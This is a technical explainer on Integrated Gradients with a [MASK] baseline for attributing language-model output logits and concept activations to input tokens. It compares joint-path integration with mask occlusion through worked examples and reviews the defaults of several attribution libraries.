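# Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] Baseline: Attributing Language Model Outputs and Concept Activations to Input Tokens

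## Token embeddings, the [MASK] token and the question attribution asks

Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] baseline estimates how much each piece of an input text contributed to a number that a language model computed from that text. The number may be the score of a word in the model's output or the strength of a concept inside the model. The method starts from a version of the text in which a placeholder, the [MASK] token, replaces the words. It then moves in small steps to the real text, adding up the model's sensitivity to each word along the way. Researchers use input attribution methods like this one to check what a model relied on, such as whether a translation system chose a masculine form because of the word "doctor".

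### From text to logits

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has 100,281 (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

A token's embedding is a list of numbers stored as one row of a learned table. In the smaller version of BERT, the list has 768 entries. [MASK] also has its own row. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) defines the table of a masked language model as a matrix with $V+1$ rows, $V$ for the ordinary vocabulary and one for [MASK]. The [MASK] embedding is therefore a point in the same space as the embeddings of "France" or "the", and a straight line can connect it to any of them. BERT also adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment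 it belongs to. Replacing only the token embedding with the [MASK] embedding leaves these two vectors unchanged, so the model still has the information that there is a token at that position.

A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers in which the positions exchange information. At the end each position holds a hidden state $h$, a vector that summarises the token and its context. The output layer has one weight vector $W_y$ for every candidate output token $y$, and the raw score of that candidate, its logit, is a dot product:

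$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, uses the prompt "The capital of France is". If a toy model with two-number hidden states has $h = (2, 1)$, then weights of $(1.5, 0.5)$ for "Paris" and $(1, 0.2)$ for "Lyon" give logits of 3.5 and 2.2. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which makes "Paris" about 3.7 times as probable as "Lyon".

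The target, which is the single number that an attribution explains, can be either the logit or the probability. The logit is simpler because a probability also depends on all the other logits. For example, a prompt word can make "Paris" more probable just by lowering the logit of "Lyon". The logit is also linear in the hidden state $h$, so if $h$ is written as a sum of parts, the logit splits exactly into one contribution per part. The treatment of concepts below relies on this.

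### What a gradient measures, and what it misses

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$. The gradient $g_i = \partial \ell_y / \partial e_i$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and it predicts how the logit responds to a small nudge $\delta$:

$$\ell_y(e_i + \delta) \approx \ell_y(e_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

The nudged vector generally doesn't match any token's embedding, but the network can still compute an output from it. This makes gradient methods possible for text, but it also means they evaluate the model on inputs that no actual text could produce.

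The 768 sensitivities for a word must be combined into a single score. Two options are the length of the gradient vector and its dot product with the embedding ("gradient times input"), and the choice matters a good deal. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review that a BERT classifier labels for sentiment. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the gradient's length, the lowest from gradient times input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients.

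Even with that choice settled, a gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, make the point with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that, so its slope at $x = 2$ is 0. Any score that multiplies by this slope is therefore 0, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Potts (2022) ran this example in a Stanford course notebook and got 0 from gradient times input and 1 from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2 by the distance. The slope is 1 for half of that distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is one half, and multiplying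 it by 2 gives 1.

This flattening is called saturation. If a sentiment classifier already assigns a review a near-certain probability of being hostile, slightly weakening the word "hideous" may barely change its output, even if removing the word would change the classification. Madsen and colleagues make the general point that gradients measure the effect of infinitesimal changes, while the person asking usually wants to know the effect of removing the word. The two effects roughly match if the model is close to linear over the whole change, but ordinary training does not push models toward such linearity.

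### Compared with what?

The answer of 1 in the toy example depended on starting from $x = 0$. From $x = 0.5$ the output rises by only 0.5, and from $x = 1$ it does not rise at all, even though the function and the input are the same. We can therefore say how much an input mattered only relative to some alternative, which the literature calls the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a baseline to how people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

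For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, but text has no such obvious candidate. Deleting a word changes more than that word, because every later word shifts position. They chose a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, but conceded that such a vector is not a valid input to a text model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline showed no discernible pattern in a question-answering example. It tentatively attributes this to the baseline and describes the choice of a better one as an open issue.

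[MASK] is attractive here because some models learn during training to predict words from inputs that contain it. With [MASK] as the absent state, the question becomes a subtraction. Madsen and colleagues define the score of token $i$ as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the real input and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the same input with a stand-in for absence at position $i$. Computing this directly with [MASK] as the stand-in is mask occlusion, and it takes one extra run of the model per token. Integrated Gradients compares the same kind of end points but follows the gradient between them. The definition comes with a condition: the subtraction is meaningful only if inputs like $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ are in-distribution, that is, of a kind the model met during training. (Whether [MASK] then really behaves like missing information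 is an empirical matter, and a later section takes it up.) Language models differ a great deal on that condition.

### Three training schemes

**BERT-style masking.** Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the positions in each training text at random and train the model to recover the original tokens there. They put [MASK] at 80% of the chosen positions and a random token at 10%, and leave the original token at the remaining 10%. A text of 1,000 tokens would then have about 120 [MASK] tokens, 15 random ones and 15 unchanged ones, with the other 850 tokens intact. They use this mixture because [MASK] does not occur in fine-tuning, the later stage in which users normally train BERT further on a specific task such as sentiment classification. The BERT classifiers on which researchers have often tested attribution methods were therefore trained on [MASK] only in the earlier stage, and almost always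 with most of the surrounding text in place.

**Masked diffusion.** A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in [MASK] tokens over several steps, and its training has to cover every stage of that process. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text they draw a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, replace each token with [MASK] independently with probability $t$, and compute the loss on the masked positions only:

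$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{MASK}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text of length $L$, $x_t$ is its masked version, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere. A text masked at rate $t$ has about $tL$ masked positions, so the factor $1/t$ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the sum.

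During training, LLaDA sees an average of half the tokens replaced with [MASK], compared with 12% for BERT, and its masking rate goes up to 100%. Inputs that are almost entirely [MASK] are therefore routine for LLaDA but practically never occur in BERT's training. This difference matters for any attribution that starts from a fully masked text.

*DSL-LLaDA* points out, however, that even in masked diffusion a position is either fully visible or fully masked, so training includes no embedding between [MASK] and a word. Also, when Nie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA to follow instructions, they masked only the response and left the prompt whole. The prompt is usually the part of the text that a user wants to attribute an answer to.

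**Next-token prediction.** Most well-known language models, including the GPT family, learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$ over the positions in the text. This training doesn't require a placeholder token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) notes that GPT-2 has no mask token and recommends the padding token for such models. One could add a [MASK] row to the embedding table, but its values would be arbitrary without further training. Madsen and colleagues make a similar objection to padding and zero vectors, since next-token training doesn't teach the model to treat either as missing information.

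### Concept activations

Attribution can also target a concept activation instead of an output token. A concept activation is a number inside the model that measures how strongly some concept, such as legal language or politeness, is present at a given position. One way to get these activations is to train a sparse autoencoder on a finished model. This small second network rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, and people then try to name the features. Another way is to build the concepts into the model. Guide Labs' announcement of *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 concepts named in advance and about 100,000 more that the model developed in training. A residual carries whatever part of the hidden state the concepts do not account for. A concept's name may not cover everything its activation carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example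 of a concept labelled "sports" whose activation also carries hidden information about gender. An attribution would explain that activation correctly but could still mislead anyone who trusted the label.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

With concepts in the picture, "why did the model write this?" can mean several different things.

| Question | Target | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
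| Which tokens drove the output? | an output logit | the input tokens |
| Which concepts drove the output? | an output logit | the concepts |
| Which tokens drove a concept? | a concept activation | the input tokens |

The classic use of attribution is to score input tokens by how much they contribute to an output. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system with Integrated Gradients and found that the German "morgen" depended mostly on the English "morning".

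In a model like Steerling-8B, computing how much each concept contributes to an output does not require gradients. The concepts enter the hidden state as a sum and the output layer is linear, so each concept's contribution to a logit is its activation times a fixed weight.

Scoring tokens for a concept requires gradients again, because the computation between the embeddings and the activation is nonlinear. Bau Lab suggests using these scores to find which markers, such as "please" or "thank you", activate a politeness feature. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) runs Integrated Gradients for each concept active in a sentence, with that concept's activation as the target. The paper calls gradient-based scores noisy and often diffuse, but useful for intuition.

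Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose "France" strongly activates a concept for European geography. If the fixed weight from that concept to "Paris" is close to zero, the concept contributed almost nothing to this output, even though it was strongly active. "France" may still have been decisive through other concepts or the residual. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes a feature's reading, which determines the tokens that switch it on, from its writing, which determines the output tokens it promotes. A feature can be easy to interpret on one side and hard to interpret on the other. That analysis uses the model's weights, so it describes what a feature responds to in general, whereas attribution concerns one particular text.

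### Where the method came from

Sundararajan and colleagues published Integrated Gradients in 2017, using the zero vector as the baseline for text. BERT appeared the following year and brought a trained [MASK] embedding into wide use. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues tested [MASK] as a baseline for BERT classifiers, as one of many configurations. Enguehard proposed in 2023 that [MASK] replace the padding token as the baseline in any model that has a [MASK] token. He argued that an untrained padding vector may happen to lie close to a particular word, while [MASK] is trained to stand in for any word. He tested BERT and two close relatives, all fine-tuned to classify sentiment.

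In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a large generative masked diffusion model whose output can be traced to prompt tokens, concepts and training data. Madsen and colleagues trace the output to prompt tokens by applying Integrated Gradients to the output logit, with the [MASK] embedding as the baseline.

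## Attributing an output token to the input tokens

Suppose a masked diffusion model has received the prompt "The capital of France is" and filled the next position with "Paris". To find out which prompt tokens led to that word, we take the logit of "Paris" at that position as the target and compute a score for each prompt token. As before, $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $\ell_y$ is the logit, and $m$ now stands for the [MASK] embedding. The procedure is:

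1. Choose the output token $y$ and the state of the text in which to read its logit.
2. Choose the prompt tokens to score, and make $m$ the baseline for each of them.
3. Choose a number of steps $S$ and divide the straight line from $m$ to $e_i$ into $S$ equal parts. With $S = 4$, the points lie a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way to the real embedding.
4. At each point, run the model forward to get the logit and backward to get the gradient of the logit with respect to the token's embedding.
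5. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $e_i - m$, and sum over the embedding dimensions.
6. Average over the $S$ points.

Madsen and colleagues write this as a single formula, Equation 16 in their paper. In the notation used here it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (e_i - m)\cdot \nabla_{e_i^{(s)}}\,\ell_y, \qquad e_i^{(s)} = m + \frac{s}{S}(e_i - m)$$

For example, with two-number embeddings, [MASK] might be $m = (1, 0)$ and "France" $(3, 1)$, a difference of $(2, 1)$. With $S = 2$, the model runs at $(2, 0.5)$ and $(3, 1)$. If the gradients there are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.1)$, their dot products with the difference are 2.5 and 0.5, and "France" scores the average, 1.5. The score is in logits, so moving "France" from [MASK] to its real embedding accounts for about 1.5 of the logit of "Paris".

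With more and more steps, the average approaches an integral, which is how Sundararajan and colleagues define the method:

$$\phi_i = (e_i - m)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i}\,\ell_y\,(\text{input at fraction } \alpha \text{ of the path})\; d\alpha$$

The phrase "input at fraction $\alpha$ of the path" is deliberately vague. The gradient for "France" depends on the whole input, including the embeddings of "capital" and "of" at that point on the path, and neither formula specifies what those embeddings are.

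### Why the scores add up

The standard version of Integrated Gradients moves every attributed token at once. On this joint path, at fraction $\alpha$, the input is

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \big(m + \alpha(e_1 - m),\ \dots,\ m + \alpha(e_N - m)\big)$$

The logit along the path is then a function of a single variable, $g(\alpha) = \ell_y(\gamma(\alpha))$. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of what each moving token contributes:

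$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (e_i - m)\cdot \nabla_{e_i}\,\ell_y(\gamma(\alpha))$$

Integrating the term for token $i$ from 0 to 1 gives exactly $\phi_i$. Integrating the left side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mask}})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\text{mask}}$ is the same text with [MASK] at every attributed position. This is completeness. The proof requires the logit to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from the usual components meet this condition. A target that jumped from one flat level to another would not. Its gradient would be zero on both sides of the jump, and no sum of gradients would register the change.

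The scores divide up the difference between the token's logit on the actual prompt and its logit on the fully masked prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that this difference is roughly equal to the output itself. That advice suits probabilities, but a logit of zero has no special meaning. A common word such as "the" may have a high logit even when the prompt is fully masked, and the scores don't explain that part of the logit.

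### What the other tokens do in the meantime

Madsen and colleagues do not specify whether the other prompt tokens also move from the baseline to their actual values. They describe the output changing "as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value", which suggests that all the tokens move. But they define input attribution as the effect of replacing one token, and they justify the path by the model's extensive training in replacing "a token". The code doesn't settle it either. The notebooks listed in the repository for Guide Labs' *Steerling* cover text generation, the contributions of concepts to a logit, and concept attribution for longer passages, but not this formula.

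The alternative to the joint path is to keep all other tokens at their real embeddings while token $i$ moves alone. The logit is again a function of one variable, $g_i(\alpha)$, but now only one term appears in its slope:

$$g_i'(\alpha) = (e_i - m)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}\,\ell_y(e_1, \dots,\ m + \alpha(e_i - m),\ \dots, e_N)$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$\phi_i = g_i(1) - g_i(0) = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

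with [MASK] as the stand-in at position $i$. This is the mask occlusion score. The equality is exact, and it holds whatever the model does between the two end points. The logit could plunge by 50 halfway along and then recover, and the negative slopes on the way down would cancel the positive ones on the way up. So one extra forward pass per token, with no gradients at all, yields the same number as the whole integral.

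Enguehard derived this identity in 2023 for his method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, which uses the one-token path with a [MASK] baseline. He presents the identity as a per-word form of completeness and notes that the word scores need not add up to the change from a fully masked sentence. He did not compare his method with mask occlusion, which would have given the same word totals before normalisation.

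The identity means that if Equation 16 describes the one-token path, integrating takes more computation than the equivalent subtraction and is slightly less accurate. If it describes the joint path, integrating gives a result that a single subtraction can't, but that result no longer estimates the quantity that Madsen and colleagues set out to measure. They consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the logit changes when someone masks a token. Mask occlusion meets that requirement for single tokens by definition. Scores from the joint path can be far from the actual change, as a two-token case shows.

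### Two tokens, worked through

Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of two tokens between the [MASK] embedding, at 0, and their real embeddings, at 1, and let $f(a, b)$ be the target logit. The first token's score is the integral of $\partial f/\partial a$ along the path.

Say that $a$ stands for "France" and $b$ for "capital". "France" alone raises the logit of "Paris" by 4, "capital" alone does nothing, and the two together raise it by 10. One function with this behaviour is

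$$f(a,b) = 4a + 6ab$$

Its slopes are $\partial f/\partial a = 4 + 6b$ and $\partial f/\partial b = 6a$. On the joint path both variables equal $\alpha$, so "France" scores $\int_0^1 (4 + 6\alpha)\,d\alpha = 7$ and "capital" scores $\int_0^1 6\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. On the one-token path the other variable stays at 1, so the slopes are constant and the scores equal them, 10 for "France" and 6 for "capital". An effect of 6 occurs only when both words are present. The joint path splits this effect equally between the words, while the one-token path credits all of it to each word, so its scores sum to 16 although the logit rose by only 10.

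Now suppose the prompt contains both "French" and "France", and either is enough:

$$f(a,b) = 10\,\min(1,\ a + b)$$

On the joint path, $a + b$ reaches 1 when $\alpha$ is one half. Each token's slope is 10 before that point and 0 after it, so each token scores 5. On the one-token path, $a + b$ is always at least 1 because the other token is fully present, so the slope is 0 throughout and both tokens score 0.

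| Target | Path | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum | Change from fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4a + 6ab$ | joint | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| $4a + 6ab$ | one-token | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| $10\min(1, a+b)$ | joint | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| $10\min(1, a+b)$ | one-token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two zeros correctly measure the effect of masking "French" or "France" alone. They don't show that the model ignored both words, since masking both removes the whole 10. The fives don't predict the effect of masking only one word. A tutorial for Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, describes the same problem with removing one input at a time, using the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer." If a model predicts golf as a hobby for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, removing either fact alone may show no effect.

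The joint path has a weakness of its own. Compare $4a + 6ab$ with

$$f(a,b) = 4a + 6a^2b$$

Both functions give a logit of 0 with both tokens masked, 4 with only "capital" masked, 0 with only "France" masked, and 10 with neither masked. No experiment using only real tokens and [MASK] could therefore distinguish them. But the joint path gives "France" 8 and "capital" 2 for the second function, instead of 7 and 3, because the functions differ at blended embeddings between [MASK] and the words. The one-token path gives 10 and 6 for both functions. The end points of the joint path determine the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided between the tokens depends on the model's behaviour on blends. A later section addresses the empirical question of whether models handle such blends sensibly, which matters only for the joint path.

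### Error from a finite number of steps

The sum in Equation 16 takes its points at the right end of each interval, as does the approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues give. It includes the real input and never the baseline, so it leans towards the real end of the path. For $4a + 6ab$ with $S = 4$, the points are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their average is 0.625, where the true average of $\alpha$ is 0.5. The scores come out as

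$$4 + 6 \times 0.625 = 7.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6 \times 0.625 = 3.75$$

They sum to 11.5, and the completeness gap is 1.5. In this example the gap is $6/S$, so it falls to 0.12 at 50 steps. For smooth targets, the gap is roughly $(g'(1) - g'(0))/2S$. Scores therefore tend to be too low when the target rises steeply near [MASK] and has flattened out by the real input, which is the saturated case that motivated Integrated Gradients. For example, with the target $10\min(1, a+b)$ and five steps, each token gets 4 instead of 5.

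Placing the points better helps more than adding points. With each point in the middle of its interval, four steps give exactly 7 and 3 for the first function. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses both the positions and the weights of the points, is exact for any polynomial slope up to degree $2S - 1$. Kinks like the one in the second function remove that advantage, and real networks can bend sharply.

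Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of its target, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000. Enguehard measured the gap between the sum and the change from a fully masked sentence for a BERT sentiment classifier. On the joint path, the gap was 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250, roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. On the one-token path, it was 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50. More steps don't help there because the gap, like the surplus of 6 in the example above, comes from words whose effects depend on one another, not from numerical error.

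A small gap on the joint path is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, since errors can cancel. Take

$$f(a,b) = 5a^2 + 5(2b - b^2)$$

The true scores are 5 and 5. Four right-endpoint steps give 6.25 and 3.75, which sum to exactly 10, so the gap is zero even though each score is off by 25%. Doubling $S$ to see whether the individual scores change is a better check, but it takes more compute.

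Rounding limits how small an effect these methods can measure. Guide Labs' example code loads Steerling-8B in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers in that format are 0.125 apart. If the software computes logits of that size without converting to a more precise format, effects below about 0.1 can vanish or double. Mask occlusion is more affected because it subtracts two such numbers directly.

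### Logit, log-probability or difference

The derivation works for any single number that the model computes smoothly from the embeddings, not only a logit. The choice of target determines what the attributions measure.

The trouble with a single logit is that only differences between logits affect the output. If a prompt word raises every logit by 2, the probabilities stay as they were. Yet the word gets a score of 2 for "Paris", and would get 2 for "Lyon" as well. Using the log-probability removes this common shift:

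$$\log p_y = \ell_y - \log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

The drawback of attributing the log-probability is that it also depends on the logits of all the other candidates. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software library of that name, gives this dependence as the reason the library's default target is the logit. Captum's tools for language models attribute the log-probability instead, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*.

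The clearest target for comparing an output with a specific alternative is the difference between their logits. Any shift common to all the logits cancels, and the other candidates' logits don't affect the difference. $\ell_{\text{Paris}} - \ell_{\text{Lyon}}$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable "Paris" is than "Lyon", and was 1.3 in the previous section's toy model. Because differentiation is linear, each token's score for the difference equals its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Lyon" on the same path. For example, "capital" might score 3 for both cities and so contribute nothing to the choice between them, which a reader couldn't tell from the "Paris" scores alone.

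The same linearity applies to a longer stretch of output. If the output chunk consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the target is $\sum_t \ell_{y_t}$ and each prompt token's score is the sum of its scores for the individual output tokens. Madsen and colleagues define concept contributions for a chunk in this way. They also show Integrated Gradients scores of prompt tokens for a whole chunk, but don't write out the sum. Summed logits also accumulate the common shifts of all $K$ positions, so log-probabilities may be a better target here. In a next-token model, they also add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. With either target, opposite effects can cancel. For example, a prompt token's scores of 3 for one output token and −3 for another add up to zero. When a chunk's scores look flat, it therefore helps to check the scores for its individual tokens.

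### The logit at which step?

In a next-token model, "the logit of Paris" is unambiguous because the model computes it once, from everything to the left. A diffusion model recomputes the logits at every denoising step, and they depend on which positions still hold [MASK]. Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and fills the positions in each block in order of the model's confidence. Every position in a block can influence every other, while earlier blocks are fixed and later ones have no influence. The example call in the Guide Labs repository generates up to 128 tokens in 128 steps, so a token filled late in its block may have had dozens of different logits.

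The same prompt and final text can produce different attributions, depending on the order in which the model fills in the response. For example, a model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Paris." If it fills in "Paris" first, while the rest of the response is still masked, its information about the country has to come from the question. If it fills in "Paris" last, the response already contains "France", so the country is named twice, as in the $\min$ example, and masking "France" in the question may hardly matter. Both attributions can be correct because they describe different computations.

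One can save the text as it stood just before the model filled the position and compute the logit there to explain how the model arrived at the word. Restoring [MASK] at that position alone in the finished text shows what supports the word there, including words that the model wrote later. Masking the entire response isolates the prompt, though the model might not have produced "Paris" from that state. Computing the logit with "Paris" in place makes little sense, because the training loss covers only masked positions and so does not train the model to produce a useful output at a visible one.

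Madsen and colleagues call the target "the output logit" but do not specify the state of the other response positions, so anyone reproducing their scores has to pick one. For a whole chunk, either all its tokens share one artificial state, or each token needs its own run from the state in which the model selected it.

The scores also depend on whether the response tokens already in place count as inputs. If they stay fixed, the scores cover the prompt's direct effect and omit what "France" in the prompt contributed through "France" in the response. If the baseline replaces them with [MASK] along with the prompt, they receive part of the total attribution. In either case, positions that still hold [MASK] in the actual input score exactly zero, because $e_i - m$ is zero.

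### Signs, special tokens and word fragments

A positive score means that moving from [MASK] to the real token raised the target overall along the path, and a negative score means that it lowered the target. Madsen and colleagues propose ranking tokens by the magnitude of the change, which is reasonable for finding influential tokens but mixes evidence for and against "Paris". Keeping the signs and using absolute values only for sorting is safer.

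Taking absolute values before summing over embedding dimensions distorts the scores more than taking them afterward. If two dimensions contribute 5 and −4.5, the token's score is 0.5, but the sum of absolute values is 9.5. The 9.5 doesn't correspond to any observable change in the logit, and completeness and the identity with mask occlusion no longer hold. Rescaling is a milder change. Enguehard divides the word scores of a sentence by their overall size, which keeps their order and signs but removes the unit, so a prompt in which no word mattered much can look the same as one with a single decisive word.

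Most inputs also contain structural tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text. Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers in place when they set the other tokens of a sentence to the baseline, and Captum's tutorial also skips the start marker. Tokens left in place get no score, and the other scores add up to the change in output relative to a text of only the markers and [MASK] tokens. People usually want this, because replacing the markers too can give them part of the total, and a large score for "start of text" is not very informative.

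Tokenizers also split words. The one in Captum's tutorial breaks "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", which mean little separately. On the joint path, the fragments' scores can be added to give a score for the word, and completeness still holds. Adding up scores is unreliable with mask occlusion, because the model may well predict the missing "m" from "_Pal". Like other redundant tokens, each fragment can then score near zero even though the word matters. Masking all the fragments together avoids this. The same applies to names, dates and any phrase that functions as a unit.

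### What it costs

One step on the joint path gives gradients for all prompt tokens, so the number of gradient computations depends on $S$ and not on the number of tokens $N$. Integrating along one-token paths requires a separate set of steps for every token. Mask occlusion needs one forward pass per token, plus one for the intact text.

| Method | Computation | $N = 25$, $S = 50$ | $N = 1{,}000$, $S = 50$ |
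|---|---|---|---|
| Joint path | $S$ gradients | 50 | 50 |
| One-token paths, by integration | $N \times S$ gradients | 1,250 | 50,000 |
| Mask occlusion | $N + 1$ forward passes | 26 | 1,001 |

Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Fifty steps on the joint path therefore take about as much compute as 150 forward passes. Mask occlusion takes less compute than the joint path for prompts under about 150 tokens, and more for longer ones.

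Enguehard reports that his method took around five days for BERT on 2,000 film reviews, using a machine with one graphics card. He used 50 steps per word. Mask occlusion would have given the same totals with about a 150th of the computation, or in roughly an hour. He suggests cutting the number of steps to 10 to save time, but the identity shows that a single forward pass per word is enough, with no loss of accuracy.

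The case for occlusion is stronger when many output tokens each need their own scores. A single forward pass with "France" masked gives the new logits of every output token that shares the same state of the text, so scoring more of these tokens takes no extra passes. The joint path needs a separate backward pass for each output token at each step. In Captum's tutorial, the prompt has 18 tokens and the output has 15. Scoring every prompt token for every output token takes 19 forward passes with occlusion, compared with 50 forward and 750 backward passes on a 50-step joint path.

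A model that generates text block by block, such as Steerling-8B, normally saves time by storing intermediate results for earlier blocks. On the joint path, the prompt's embeddings change at every step, so the model can't reuse those results and has to process the whole prompt again. Occlusion can reuse the results for blocks before the masked token.

### Defaults in current software

None of the three main libraries uses [MASK] unless the user specifies it. By default, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses a zero baseline and 50 steps placed by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, with right-endpoint and other simple sums as options. It multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, as the method requires, and can also return the completeness gap, labeled "convergence delta". Captum's *Layer Attribution* lists the same number of steps and the same quadrature rule for the embedding-layer version,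 which is the one to use for text.

Captum's wrapper for prompts also has a default baseline of 0. The wrapper handles text as a list of token numbers, so this 0 means the token numbered 0, not a vector of zeros. The tutorial applies the embedding-layer version to a Llama model with the default baseline, and "lives" comes out as the most important word in the prompt about Dave. Llama has no trained [MASK], so it's hard to say what that result means.

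Inseq, a library for attributing generated text, lets users supply their own target, which Inseq's *Attribution Methods* describes as any function of the model's outputs that returns one number per sequence. The examples in its documentation use 100 integration steps for a translation model and 500 for GPT-2. In or before May 2024, a maintainer told the user JanAthmer that Inseq used the unknown-word token as the baseline and had no option to change it, and suggested editing the source code.

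Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* takes only 10 steps by default and leaves the baseline unset. It also reports scores for words rather than tokens and averages over each word's fragments, which breaks completeness. A word whose three fragments score 3, 2 and 1 gets 2 instead of 6, so words that the tokenizer splits look less important than they are. Summing the fragments' scores fixes this. The documentation also describes the multiplier as the input embedding. This equals the difference from the baseline when the baseline is zero, but not when it is [MASK], so users should confirm that the scores add up before trusting them.

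The baseline token needs checking even in the software for Enguehard's own method. His paper recommends [MASK], but the documentation of tint, the library that contains the method, describes the replacement for each word as the padding token.

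## Attributing a concept activation to the input tokens

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B with an online demonstration. When a visitor clicks on a stretch of output, the demonstration lists the prompt tokens that most influenced it and, separately, ranks the concepts behind it, some about tone ("clinical") and some about content ("Genetic alteration methodologies"). Nothing connects the two lists, so a visitor can't tell which prompt tokens contributed to the clinical tone, or whether the top token influenced the output through the top concept. We can connect them by keeping the integral from the previous section and changing its target from an output logit to the activation of a concept.

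### The concept layer

Steerling-8B has an extra layer between the last Transformer layer and the output layer. At every position, a small network $f$ reads the hidden state $h$ and computes one activation for each named concept:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A second network $g$ does the same for the discovered concepts and gives activations $u = \sigma(g(h))$. Each concept also has an embedding of its own, a learned vector as long as $h$, which is $K_c$ for a named concept and $U_j$ for a discovered one. The layer scales every embedding by its activation, adds up the results, and puts whatever is missing from $h$ into the residual:

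$$\hat{k} = \sum_c k_c K_c, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The output layer receives $\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. Since it is linear, the logit splits in the same way, as Madsen and colleagues show:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c k_c\,(K_c\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The weight from concept $c$ to output token $y$ is $w_{cy} = K_c \cdot W_y$. It depends on the model's parameters but not on the text. The concept contribution is the activation times this weight.

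In the toy model of the first section, the hidden state was $(2, 1)$ and the output weights of "Paris" were $(1.5, 0.5)$, so the logit was 3.5. Suppose that a concept for European geography has the embedding $(2, 0)$ and an activation of 0.9. Its weight to "Paris" is 3, so it contributes 2.7 to the logit. The residual, $(0.2, 1)$, contributes the other 0.8.

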